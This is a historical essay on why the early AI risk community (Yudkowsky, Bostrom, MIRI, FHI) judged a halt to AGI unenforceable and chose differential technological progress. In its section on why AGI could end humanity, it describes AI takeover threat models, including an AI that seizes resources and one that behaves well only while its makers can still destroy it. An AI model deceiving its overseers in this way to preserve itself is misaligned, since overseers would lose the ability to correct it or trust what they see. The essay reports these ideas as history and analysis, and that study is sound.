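# Why the early AI risk community judged halting AI infeasible and chose differential progress

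## The people, the institutions and the ideas they started from

Between about 2000 and 2015, a small group of writers argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that humans do, could destroy humanity. Most worked at or around a non-profit called the Singularity Institute or a research centre at Oxford. Hardly any asked the world to stop building AGI. They thought someone would build it regardless and nobody could enforce a ban. Instead, they looked for ways to change the order in which technologies arrive, so that people would know how to make AI safe before they knew how to make it powerful. Some hoped to build a safe AI themselves.

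### The institutions and who worked there

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence came first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then twenty, founded it in July 2000 to bring about AI, with funding from his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a wiki chronology, the institute gave its purpose on tax forms until 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky had at first wanted to hasten the arrival of such a machine. At some point between 2000 and 2003 he realised that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily follow human morality, and he made safety the centre of his work. The institute still intended to build AI, however. In its 2007 mission statement it aimed to develop safe and stable AGI, and in its 2013 statement it still planned to implement a smarter-than-human intelligence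 itself "as necessary". Because it thought it might have to build an AGI, the institute was unlikely to campaign for a ban on building one.

The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. The immediate reason was that Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, the month before, and the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion between their names. MIRI (2013) added that researchers had said they felt awkward about working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and that its priorities were shifting towards technical research.

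The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) opened at Oxford in November 2005. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed it until the university closed it in April 2024. Its first funding came from a gift of more than £70 million to Oxford from the philanthropist James Martin. Only a small portion of the gift went to Bostrom's project, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. In its closing statement, FHI said its topics had once struggled "at the margins of a single philosophy department".

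Mailing lists and blogs connected the early AI risk community. Yudkowsky's Singularitarian list began in March 1999 and SL4 (short for "Shock Level Four", a list about superintelligent AI and threats to human survival) in February 2000. The economist Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote there until he set up the forum LessWrong in February 2009. Many of the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows first came across its ideas on LessWrong. Much of the community's reasoning about whether to halt AI survives in posts and comment threads, which are franker but much less careful than journal articles.

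Yudkowsky was the Singularity Institute's leading theorist. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman spent much of their time trying to publish the group's ideas in academic venues, and Shulman wrote its main paper on arms control. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and ran the institute from November of that year until 2015. Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build his own AGI, became its Director of Research in 2007, and the institute helped start his OpenCog project the next year. He later publicly disputed the institute's central fears.

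At Oxford, Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary, including "existential risk", which he defined in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He and Anders Sandberg wrote a 2008 roadmap for emulating human brains in software. Sandberg later wrote an insider's history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), which he calls neither unbiased nor complete. Stuart Armstrong studied ways of confining or limiting a powerful AI, and in 2014 published *Smarter Than Us*, a short book on the danger from AI.

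### Why they thought AGI could end humanity

A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. These writers expected AGI to lead to one, because designing AI is intellectual work that an AGI could do. The British mathematician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine smart enough to improve its own design would then be better at finding further improvements, and would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this feedback loop an "intelligence explosion". Later authors called it the Singularity, which gave the institute its name.

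The self-improvement loop need not accelerate, as Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) acknowledged in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's short statement of its case. Each gain makes the AI a better researcher, but the easiest gains come first, so progress accelerates only if the AI's ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next gain. They gave reasons for expecting that it would. Computing power might be plentiful by the time anyone wrote the right software, so the AI could run fast and in many copies. Human intelligence is also probably far below the upper limit, since humans are just the first species able to produce a technological civilisation and "possibly" the dumbest that could. An AI with humanlike research ability might therefore reach superintelligence before researchers and policy-makers had adequate safety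 measures ready. These arguments make acceleration plausible, but nobody had measured its rate, which the paper concedes is hard to estimate. Hanson argued against a sudden takeoff in a long exchange with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias in late 2008.

Yudkowsky and colleagues expected harm even from an AI that was merely indifferent to people. They drew on work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who had argued that many AI designs will tend towards maximising some goal. More energy and material help with almost any goal. An AI whose only aim is to prove theorems, for example, would do better with more computers and more power to run them. Humans need some of the same resources to stay alive. A superintelligent AI with access to data networks and advanced robotics could take all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and if it had a better use for that energy than keeping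 people alive, people would probably die.

Testing might not catch the problem beforehand. An AI with such a goal could behave well for as long as its makers could destroy it, since being destroyed would stop it from reaching the goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues concluded that a broad range of designs could look safe at first and still cause human extinction once an intelligence explosion was under way.

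Yudkowsky calls the remedy Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose goals benefit humans and continue to do so as it improves itself. The 2010 paper splits the task into keeping the goals fixed and choosing the right ones.

These writers were fairly hopeful that an AI's goals could be kept fixed. You cannot prove that a chess computer will beat the world champion, but you can inspect its program and see that it searches for winning positions. Similarly, they thought it might be possible to guarantee what an AI is trying to do without guaranteeing what happens. The guarantee would have to hold through perhaps a million successive changes to the AI's own code. They compared the AI to Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and so would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. An AI should preserve most goals for the same reason, provided that it can correctly foresee the effects of its own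 changes, which is a large proviso. It would preserve a badly chosen goal just as well, which is much of the reason these writers thought humanity might get only one attempt.

Choosing the goals looked harder. Human values are extremely complicated, and people cannot fully identify them through introspection, so a short list of built-in commands would leave most of them out. Values also change, often for the better. In the paper's example, an AI programmed with the explicit morality of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. The paper suggested that an AI could learn values by studying people, or do what people would tell it to do if they knew more and had thought longer. This was a direction for research, and nobody had a design for such an AI.

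The two institutes rated the danger differently. FHI also studied nuclear war, pandemics, synthetic biology and nanotechnology. In 2012 Muehlhauser began a LessWrong series called *AI Risk and Opportunity*, and a commenter with inside knowledge of FHI's thinking reported that its researchers did not consider an intelligence explosion and an AI takeover inevitable. By this account, they gave each step (that AGI arrives this century, that an explosion follows, that the explosion ends in disaster) a probability between 20% and 80%, and the product was between 10% and 20%. The commenter was quoting from memory and could not find the figures, but the arithmetic is plausible, since three steps at 50% each multiply to 12.5%. The same commenter agreed with the Singularity Institute about the size of the risk but doubted that anyone could finish a Friendly AI in time.

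### Money and standing

These were very small operations. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed staff of the Singularity Institute in February 2011 and published notes with rough figures (Karnofsky 2011). The institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned $80,000 and Salamon $36,000, while some of the fellows lived on room, board and $1,500 a month. In November 2009 the institute discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts of $631,794. Staff told Karnofsky that a project to build a Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year, but that they did not yet have the groundwork or the team for one.

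Few people listened to them, either. Karnofsky accepted that an unfriendly AI could wipe out humanity but did not endorse the institute. He said he had seen few decisive rebuttals of its arguments, but that this might be because the people best placed to respond were "more or less ignoring you". Staff replied that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days going round the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal, had found none, and had become a donor. This is weak evidence, because the story comes from the organisation he gave money to and he spent only a few days asking around. Better evidence of outside interest came in December 2009, when the third edition of the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, became the first to mention Yudkowsky and Friendly AI.

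Most AI researchers thought AGI was remote, and the field had reason to be wary of forecasts after the optimistic predictions from its founding conference at Dartmouth in 1956 failed. Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to build a human-level AI and that they could not be confident of seeing one within a few decades. They claimed only that nobody could rule it out. There were also no large laboratories devoted to AGI. DeepMind, the first company of any size with that aim, was founded in 2010. The people considering a halt saw AGI as a software problem waiting for new insight, so they had no obvious firm to regulate or facility to inspect. There were also only a couple of dozen of them, and they had trouble getting AI professors to answer them.

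### The texts

The argument over halting AI runs through about a dozen works:

- 1965: Good, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the source of the intelligence explosion.
- April 2000: Bill Joy, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a call in *Wired* to give up some lines of technology.
- June 2001: Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*, the Singularity Institute's first full treatment of the subject.
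- 2002: Bostrom, *Existential Risks*, which also proposed "differential technological development", the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect.
- 2003: Bostrom, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on what is at stake in creating a superintelligence.
- 2008: Yudkowsky, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter that he had drafted by about 2005.
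- July 2009: Shulman, *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions*, a conference paper.
- 2010: Yudkowsky and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.
- May 2012: Karnofsky, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, the most prominent outside critique.
- 2012–2013: Muehlhauser and Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, which widened Bostrom's proposal from technologies to knowledge in general.
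- 2014: Bostrom, *Superintelligence*, the book that took the subject to a large public.

### Could anyone halt AI, and should anyone?

These texts often run together the questions of whether a halt would be good and whether it could work. The 2010 paper answers both in two sentences. Against Joy's wish for global restriction, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that a well-designed AI could bring enormous benefits, which is a reason not to want a halt. They added that the prospect of those benefits, along with the competitive advantages of having AI, would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce, which is a reason to expect a halt to fail. Because the same benefits appear in both arguments, readers can easily mistake support for one as support for the other. Yet a person can believe that a worldwide halt would save humanity and despair of ever getting one, or believe that governments could manage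 it and that it would be a terrible loss. In the thread under *AI Risk and Opportunity*, the commenter who reported FHI's estimates thought that attempts to stop people from building dangerous AIs were unlikely to succeed, and saw no drawback in steering such projects towards a safer design. Someone replied that there might be one if the right thing was to push them not to build an AGI at all. Whether a halt could work depends on things like the record of past treaties and how easily a secret project can hide, while whether it would be good depends on how likely AGI is to go wrong, what humanity would forgo by waiting, and what else might kill people in the meantime.

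## What relinquishment meant, and the first replies to it

The argument over halting AI began as an argument over halting three technologies at once. People called such a halt "relinquishment", meaning the deliberate giving up of a line of technology. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, popularized the term in April 2000 with his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*. People used it for anything from a permanent worldwide ban to a rule of good practice among engineers, so they were often arguing about different things.

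### Five policies that are easy to confuse

A permanent ban means nobody may ever develop the technology. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) took relinquishment of AI and nanotechnology (the building of machines atom by atom) to aim at such a ban, which would keep them "from ever once being developed by any party". A moratorium halts work until some condition is met. Slowing lets work continue at a lower rate, and regulation lets it continue under rules. Reordering changes which technologies come first, though all of them may still arrive eventually.

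An argument can rule out the permanent ban without ruling out the other four. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) rejected relinquishment partly because nobody had ever given up a general, multi-use technology "for good". Weng and colleagues, whose proposal they cite, considered banning AGI either permanently or until society could handle a conflict between human and robot values. The lack of precedent counts against the permanent ban but not against a moratorium. In the same survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy were "generally supportive of regulation".

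A ban on AGI fails if a single project continues, and Yudkowsky thought humanity far too divided to prevent that. This argument doesn't apply to slowing AI, because he expected public disapproval to slow it even without a worldwide agreement. He objected to slowing for other reasons, which have to be judged on their own.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argued that nobody could fully enforce a ban in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. This matters little for ozone-destroying chemicals, because the damage depends on the total released, and a rule that most producers obey prevents most of it. But a single breach of a ban on nanobots that replicate in the wild could destroy humanity. The value of imperfectly enforced AI regulation therefore depends on whether AI is more like the chemicals or the nanobots.

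Bostrom also thought it was probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. Proposals to change the order in which technologies arrive start from that assumption. Yudkowsky expected both AI and nanotechnology to arrive, and wanted AI first because he thought safe AI would reduce the risks of nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the risks of AI.

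### Joy's essay

Joy gave an early version of his argument at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in October 1999. In *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, he predicted that by 2029 people would be able to build, in quantity, computers a million times more powerful than the personal computers of the day. Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology* in autumn 2000 that, in the *Wired* essay, Joy warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could make humans an endangered species. Robotics here included AGI. The inventor Ray Kurzweil said he had helped bring these dangers to Joy's attention.

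Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, listed the dangers Joy had described in the order they might arrive. College laboratories would soon be able to make designer pathogens. Some decades later, self-replicating nanobots might spread like an unstoppable "non-biological cancer". Finally, there would be robots more intelligent than people, and nobody could count on them to stay friendly.

Self-replication makes these technologies different from earlier weapons. A nuclear bomb explodes once, and making another takes rare materials and a large plant. A pathogen or a nanobot could copy itself using materials around it, so a single release from a small laboratory might do worldwide damage. Controlling materials is then of little use, because the scarce ingredient is knowledge. Joy therefore asked scientists to give up some research as well as some products. He wrote that humanity should protect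 itself "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", a phrase the philosopher Max More quoted with disgust in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). Joy's model was the atomic scientists, whose experience he thought showed that researchers must accept personal responsibility and consider consequences before a project gathers momentum.

The argument fits AI less well than it fits germs. Programs copy easily, but the Singularity Institute mainly feared what a single very intelligent machine could do. A rule against self-replication would leave most of that danger in place.

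### Kurzweil, More and Dertouzos

Kurzweil agreed with Joy about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible. But he and Joy disagreed about how much to give up. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted to renounce modern technology altogether. Joy wanted to renounce broad fields such as nanotechnology. Kurzweil wanted to renounce only particular dangerous designs, an approach he called "fine-grained" relinquishment.

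Kurzweil thought broad relinquishment would sacrifice benefits and defeat its own purpose. Biotechnology could produce a plague, but it had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments. Nobody could cancel nanotechnology as one might cancel a single programme, because it was the natural result of miniaturisation throughout industry. For a company or country with competitors, giving up technological advance would be "economic suicide", a phrase that also appears in his contribution to MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. He added that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave terrorists with a monopoly on the expertise. That is plausible for technology a small group can make in secret, but much less so for technology that requires a large organisation.

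His examples of fine-grained relinquishment came from nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, had proposed that engineers not build physical devices able to replicate in a natural environment. In Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", a nanobot carries no copy of its own blueprint and has to fetch it from a secure central server, whose operators can refuse to send it. Either restriction would leave most of nanotechnology unaffected.

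Kurzweil took some comfort from how little damage computer viruses had done, which he estimated at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people got from the computers and networks that carried them. Computer viruses rarely kill anyone, but he thought this helped his case, because people would respond far more intensely to something that killed people. I think this is the weakest part of his reply.

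Antivirus defences improved by trial and error, through years of outbreaks that everyone survived. Bostrom wrote that existential risks differ from other risks partly because trial and error doesn't work for them.

Kurzweil later admitted that AGI is a hard case for fine-grained relinquishment. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he generally supports regulation, partial relinquishment and defensive research, but believes that these may not be enough for AGI and that perhaps no current strategy can guarantee its safety. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he wrote of dangerous strong AI that "there is no purely technical strategy that is workable", a passage quoted in Bill Hibbard's *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*. Kurzweil's fallback was to foster good values in society, in the hope that AIs closely integrated with it would reflect them.

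AGI has no obvious part to give up. A nanobot can do useful work without being able to replicate, but the general problem-solving ability that makes an AGI dangerous is also what people want it for. James Hughes later objected that no clear line divides safe AGI research from dangerous research. The best candidate for relinquishment is probably a program's ability to rewrite itself, but Yudkowsky wanted a Friendly AI to have that ability so that it could find and remove its programmers' mistakes.

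More's reply for the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation that wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, had come out in May 2000 and was much angrier. He thought six billion people would never agree to forgo technologies with such medical and military value, when they had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because only careful people would disarm. He accepted fine-grained relinquishment as a voluntary practice, but expected less cautious developers to ignore it, so he wanted open societies to speed up and build defences. He granted that runaway AI was a real danger, and proposed that people absorb the technology into their own bodies and organisations so that humans and machines never became opposing sides.

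More also had an ethical objection that would apply even if relinquishment worked. Part of it was that people would die from disease and ageing when new technology might have saved them. He also valued the unfettered search for knowledge above mere survival, so he would not think relinquishment the most ethical choice even if it improved the odds of human survival. Bostrom could not have agreed with that ranking, since his own rule of thumb was to maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster.

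Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, raised an objection that applies to more than bans. In the extracts in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asks whether cars have been good for society on balance. He argues that if people cannot settle that even with hindsight, they cannot pick out in advance which technologies to forgo. By the same reasoning, they cannot pick out which ones to speed up, so if the argument defeats a ban, it also defeats changing the order in which technologies are developed. It also gives no reason to expect that going ahead will turn out well.

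### Yudkowsky's policy chapter

Unlike Joy's other critics, Yudkowsky made AI central. The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* marks regulation and relinquishment with a minus sign and what he calls selective support with a plus sign.

He first warns that people compare existential risks badly. Suppose one plan has a 5% chance of avoiding all existential risk and a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, while a second plan is certain to face a 20% risk. Some people will prefer the first plan because it might avoid all the risk, although its total risk is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%.

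These numbers are only illustrative, and the conclusion depends mostly on the 90%. If an attempt at relinquishment succeeds with probability *p* and leaves a risk *r* when it fails, it beats the 20% plan whenever (1 − *p*) × *r* is less than 20%. With *r* at 90%, *p* has to be above about 78%. With *r* at 25%, *p* only has to be above 20%. If failure leaves the risk unchanged at 20%, any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. Yudkowsky therefore needed to show both that relinquishment would probably fail and that a failed attempt would make things considerably worse.

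He doubted that relinquishment could succeed, and he attacked Joy's use of "we". If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he wrote, "we" could more easily decide to end world hunger. He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses, as a test case before he would believe in a worldwide shift away from computing.

He predicted that a movement strong enough to start banning AI but too weak to stop it would cripple the academic spread of ideas about Friendly AI, take projects out of public view and hand the lead to states or factions that cared less about safety. Meanwhile, growing computing power would make AI easier to build but no easier to make Friendly. These are reasonable guesses about politics, but he gave no example of a ban that had these effects. His claim that advocates of relinquishment would be unlikely to notice or care about such effects is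 speculation about their psychology, and isn't evidence that the effects would occur.

He conceded that relinquishment might delay AI by a few years, but he didn't think the delay was worth letting a noncompliant state or faction develop AI first. The value of a delay depends on how much safety work remains. In 2001 he expected even a hurried project to spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, and if safety is such a small part of the work, a delay gains little. By 2010 he and his colleagues were calling the choice of an AI's goals a research problem for which nobody had a design, which would make a few extra years much more valuable.

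He objected to regulation because he expected legislators to choose rules that merely sounded plausible. Every proposal he had heard involved some "unbreakable" feature like the laws in Isaac Asimov's robot stories, and he thought it was a mistake to design an AI as if it were a prisoner to restrain. Even with a correct theory, he did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and let a court verify compliance. An inspector can check fairly easily whether a nanobot encrypts its blueprint, but Friendliness is harder to check, like good programming style. A programmer who does not understand modular code can satisfy a legal requirement for it by writing code that only looks modular.

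Yudkowsky thought a review board would help only if at least one leading project were less competent than the board, and he feared the trouble it would cause all the others. He preferred to rely on the smartest researchers to have the most advanced projects. Yet he had argued earlier in the chapter that growing computing power would eventually let people build AI with much less insight than they would need to make it Friendly. His reason for trusting the leaders would then no longer hold, and a mediocre board might be an improvement.

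Selective support means picking the technology you prefer and trying to accelerate it. Its practical advantage is that it needs no minimum level of political power. A ban supported by a tenth of the world's governments may achieve nothing, but a tenth of a research programme's budget still pays for some research. This suited the Singularity Institute, which had few staff and no influence, and which also stood to gain support from readers who accepted the policy. However, a small amount of safety research might not be enough.

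### Would a halt be a catastrophe in itself?

Bostrom's definition of existential risk led to a different argument against giving up technology. It covers a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction, so humanity can survive an existential disaster. One of his four categories, the "crunch", consists of futures in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a condition far beyond present human capacities. His examples include a religious or ecological movement that takes over the world, stops progress, and uses surveillance or mind control to stay in power, and "technological arrest", in which the transition to posthumanity proves too difficult. Bostrom concluded that failing to develop technological civilisation would itself be an existential disaster, so humanity could not escape existential risk by doing without technology.

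This follows from the definition, which people can reject if they see nothing tragic in humanity carrying on much as it is. Even someone who accepts the definition has to ask whether a ban on AGI alone would drastically curtail humanity's potential, since people might reach much of it by other means. Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than sudden extinction and did not want them to dominate anyone's thinking.

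A temporary halt does not meet the definition, which requires a permanent loss. Bostrom counted even a worldwide dark age as endurable if it was temporary. He also argued for temporary restraint in the same paper. If a laboratory built a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler before anyone had defences against destructive nanobots, he wanted states to stop the technology from spreading, by force if necessary, until the defences were in place.

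A temporary halt might still become permanent. Enforcing it worldwide could require the kind of surveillance that keeps the static government in power in Bostrom's example, and whoever controlled that surveillance might refuse to give it up. Some other disaster might also destroy civilisation during the halt. These risks are reasons to care about who enforces a halt and how it ends, but one would have to estimate their probabilities before treating them as decisive objections.

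The length of the halt matters too. Bostrom observed that if a desirable future must include most people now alive, which he left open, then reaching it eighty years late would be an existential disaster unless life extension or cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) saved them first. Even under that condition, a ten-year moratorium would not be an existential disaster, though some people would die during it who might otherwise have lived. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early for a separate reason. He expected it to reduce other existential risks, and thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually. If a delay would reduce the dangers of superintelligence, that is a reason to wait, and his definition of existential disaster does not rule out waiting.

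## The argument that someone would build AGI regardless

Whether waiting would be worthwhile matters little if nobody can make the world wait. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both doubted that anyone could, and their reasons fit together into an argument with four premises:

1. AGI would have great commercial and military value.
2. Many companies and governments could try to build it.
3. No ban would bind all of them.
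4. One defector would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

If all four premises are true, an attempt to halt AGI fails. Neither of them set the argument out in quite this form. "Fails" could mean that a ban would break down within a year, or only that it would break down eventually, and the premises support the second claim much better than the first.

### Who would build AGI, and why

Bostrom's claim that nobody can stop a technology with large commercial potential was about technology in general, but AGI fits it about as well as any technology could. His essay *The Future of Humanity* described superintelligent machines as the last invention people would need to make, because they would be far better than human brains at science, invention and strategic thinking. Companies would pay for the machines' inventions, and armies would pay for help with strategy.

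He also observed that in the past, when one country adopted policies that stopped growth, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. A government that would prefer a world without AGI might therefore still build one, for fear of a rival. But this history is about growth as a whole, and a country can skip a single technology without falling far behind. Bostrom also noted that a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, would be an exception because it would have no outside competitor to punish a halt.

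In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), an essay for the research project AI Impacts, Katja Grace questioned whether AGI has this value at all. A machine that will probably destroy the world when someone asks it to do something is worthless to its owner too. Developers who understood this would have no economic reason to build it, and it would get built only by mistake.

A defender of the original argument can reply that mistakes are the problem, because developers disagree about how dangerous AGI is and the most optimistic of them decides when it arrives. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg called this the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several well-meaning agents can act alone, a single agent who misjudges the consequences can impose them on everyone. *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2012) showed that if the agents are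 identical, their best strategies are also Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could do better by departing from the strategy alone. Identical agents could therefore keep to a policy of restraint, if that were the best policy, without anyone forcing them to. But rival companies and states don't share the same interests, so this result gives little reason to expect restraint with AGI.

Whether many actors could build AGI depends on what building it requires. Bostrom said that a watertight ban would be exceedingly difficult in the world of his day, at least for technologies that need no rare materials or large manufacturing plants. AGI seemed to be such a technology in 2002, when the people worried about it thought of it as a software problem. If it turned out to need an enormous and expensive plant, fewer actors could build it, and Bostrom's reason for thinking a ban unenforceable would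 be weaker.

### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom later gave a more general reason to expect that someone will eventually build AGI. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom 2009) proposes the "technological completion conjecture", which holds that if scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology here is one consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

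Bostrom argued that failing to fund a line of research only postpones the capability it would produce. Work elsewhere may open an indirect route to the same capability, or general improvements in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He compared this to pouring sand into a box. Where you pour determines where the first piles form, but the box fills up if you keep pouring. For AGI, this would mean that a ban on AI research alone eventually fails, because faster computers and better brain science would keep reducing the amount of banned research needed to build it.

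Bostrom gave two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues elsewhere. A successful permanent ban on AGI would be an example of the second. The conjecture therefore can't be used to prove that such a ban would fail, because anyone who thinks the ban would succeed already thinks the conjecture has an exception. Bostrom presented the conjecture as the bold version of a milder expectation, and allowed that a reader might accept the general idea and look for exceptions.

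People sometimes state the conjecture more strongly than Bostrom did. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry, *Technological completion conjecture* (2023), extends it to every technological capability that the laws of physics allow, so one trivial gadget that nobody ever made would be a counterexample. Bostrom's wording covers only important basic capabilities, so such a gadget would not refute it. AGI is important enough that both versions would cover it.

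The conjecture also has no dates. In the short essay, Bostrom asked people who doubt that a technology will arrive whether they mean never or just not soon, and he suggested periods of fifty, two hundred and ten thousand years. This is a good question for sceptics, but it also weakens his side, because even if AGI is certain to arrive within ten thousand years, that tells us almost nothing about whether a treaty could delay it for thirty. Bostrom also pointed out that having a capability does not commit anyone to using it. A world that knew how to build AGI could in principle choose not to, although many people would have to resist the temptation when building it had become much easier.

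### Why one defector might be enough

A ban may still achieve most of its purpose even if a few actors break it. In a section of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Yudkowsky considered whether that is good enough for AGI. He classified plans by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a specific task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the member states of the United Nations. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, because an individual or a small group can make it fail catastrophically.

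He thought unanimous strategies were unworkable. Majoritarian ones sometimes work "if you have decades", but they take enormous effort and a lot of luck, and they look more effective than they are because history books record the movements that succeeded. He usually preferred local strategies, since raising $100 million is hard but far easier than bringing about global political change.

Which kind of strategy would be enough for AI depends on what AIs can do to people and to each other:

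| Strategy | Assumptions about AI that would make it fit |
| --- | --- |
| Local, easy version | The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself. One Friendly AI, working with human institutions, can hold off any number of unfriendly ones. |
| Local, difficult version | The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and can protect humanity from later AIs if it is Friendly. |
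| Majoritarian | The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe by itself. A majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones. |
| Unanimous | A single AI can destroy humanity even if Friendly AIs try to prevent it. No AI can stop people from building more AIs. |

Yudkowsky compared the unanimous case to dealing cards from a deck, where each new AI is a card and continued dealing eventually turns up the ace of clubs. Building AIs that choose to stay below some fixed level of ability would not help unless those AIs could defeat or prevent the others. He was glad that he thought this case unlikely, because he believed humanity would be doomed in it. He expected the difficult local case, in which a Friendly AI that arrives first can stop others from being built.

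Yudkowsky then applied the same classes to technology policy. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy, and halting one "tends to require an impossible unanimous strategy". People who cite him against a halt often overlook what he said about slowing down. He had already said that majoritarian strategies sometimes work for people with decades to spare, and in 2008 it was quite possible that decades remained.

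The card analogy is also a weaker argument against delay than it looks. If someone deals one card a year from a shuffled deck of 52, the ace of clubs takes 26.5 years to turn up on average. A partial ban that halved the rate of dealing would not keep the ace from turning up, but it would raise the average wait to 53 years, and a lot could happen in the extra time.

The premise that one defector is enough depends on AI improving in sudden jumps. Yudkowsky's clearest reason for expecting jumps was that an AI could improve itself. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, a single improvement starts a chain that produces about 1,667 in total (1 divided by 0.0006) before it ends. If each leads to 1.0006, the chain can continue forever. A tiny change in the AI's ability could therefore turn a modest gain into an explosion, and the first project to cross that threshold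 might have no equals. The arithmetic is right, but nobody knew the number for a real AI. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not calculate the likelihood of sharp jumps from a confirmed theory, but he thought they were more likely than not, and Hanson disagreed.

If Yudkowsky was wrong about jumps in AI capability, the case against a ban that some people would evade mostly fails. A defector with a slow-growing AI could do damage, but the rest of the world would have time to respond. Yudkowsky, who had rejected regulation in 2001, conceded that in such a world legislation might be good enough even though it could not prevent every mistake. It could, for example, require researchers to publish their plans for Friendliness, or penalise those whose AIs caused harm.

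### How long an imperfect ban would last

Suppose that 50 actors could build AGI, that each has a 98% chance of obeying a ban for a decade, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all 50 obey is 0.98^50, or about 36%. So the ban would probably fail within the decade, even though each actor is very likely to obey it.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If each actor obeys with probability 0.999, the ban survives the decade with probability 0.95. If the probability stays at 0.98 but only five actors can build AGI, it survives with probability 0.90. Reducing the number of capable actors can therefore help nearly as much as making them all almost perfectly obedient. Assuming independence may also make the ban look more fragile than it is. Governments respond to the same treaty, inspectors and news, and if they tend to obey or defect together, the chance that all of them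 obey is higher than 0.36.

The ban's 36% chance of surviving ten years means that its chance of failing is just under 10% a year. A ban with a 10% chance of failing each year lasts ten years on average. It has a 59% chance of surviving five years, 35% of surviving ten, 12% of surviving twenty and only about 0.5% of surviving fifty. Such a ban is very unlikely to prevent AGI forever, but it would be rather useful to someone who wants another decade of safety research, especially since the first defector would still have to build AGI.

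The argument is close to decisive against a permanent ban in a world of many independent powers, but it gives little reason to reject a delay, and I think this is its main weakness as people used it. Grace suspected that people thinking about AI risk generally tend to treat any force that isn't zero as unlimited. Her example was the inference that "if stalling AI can't be forever, then it's essentially zero time". She added that this diagnosis might well be unfair, and Yudkowsky, for one, had conceded in 2001 that relinquishment could delay AI by a few years.

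He did not think those years were worth letting a less careful project take the lead. The arithmetic does not address that objection, which is weaker if the careful project would also have failed.

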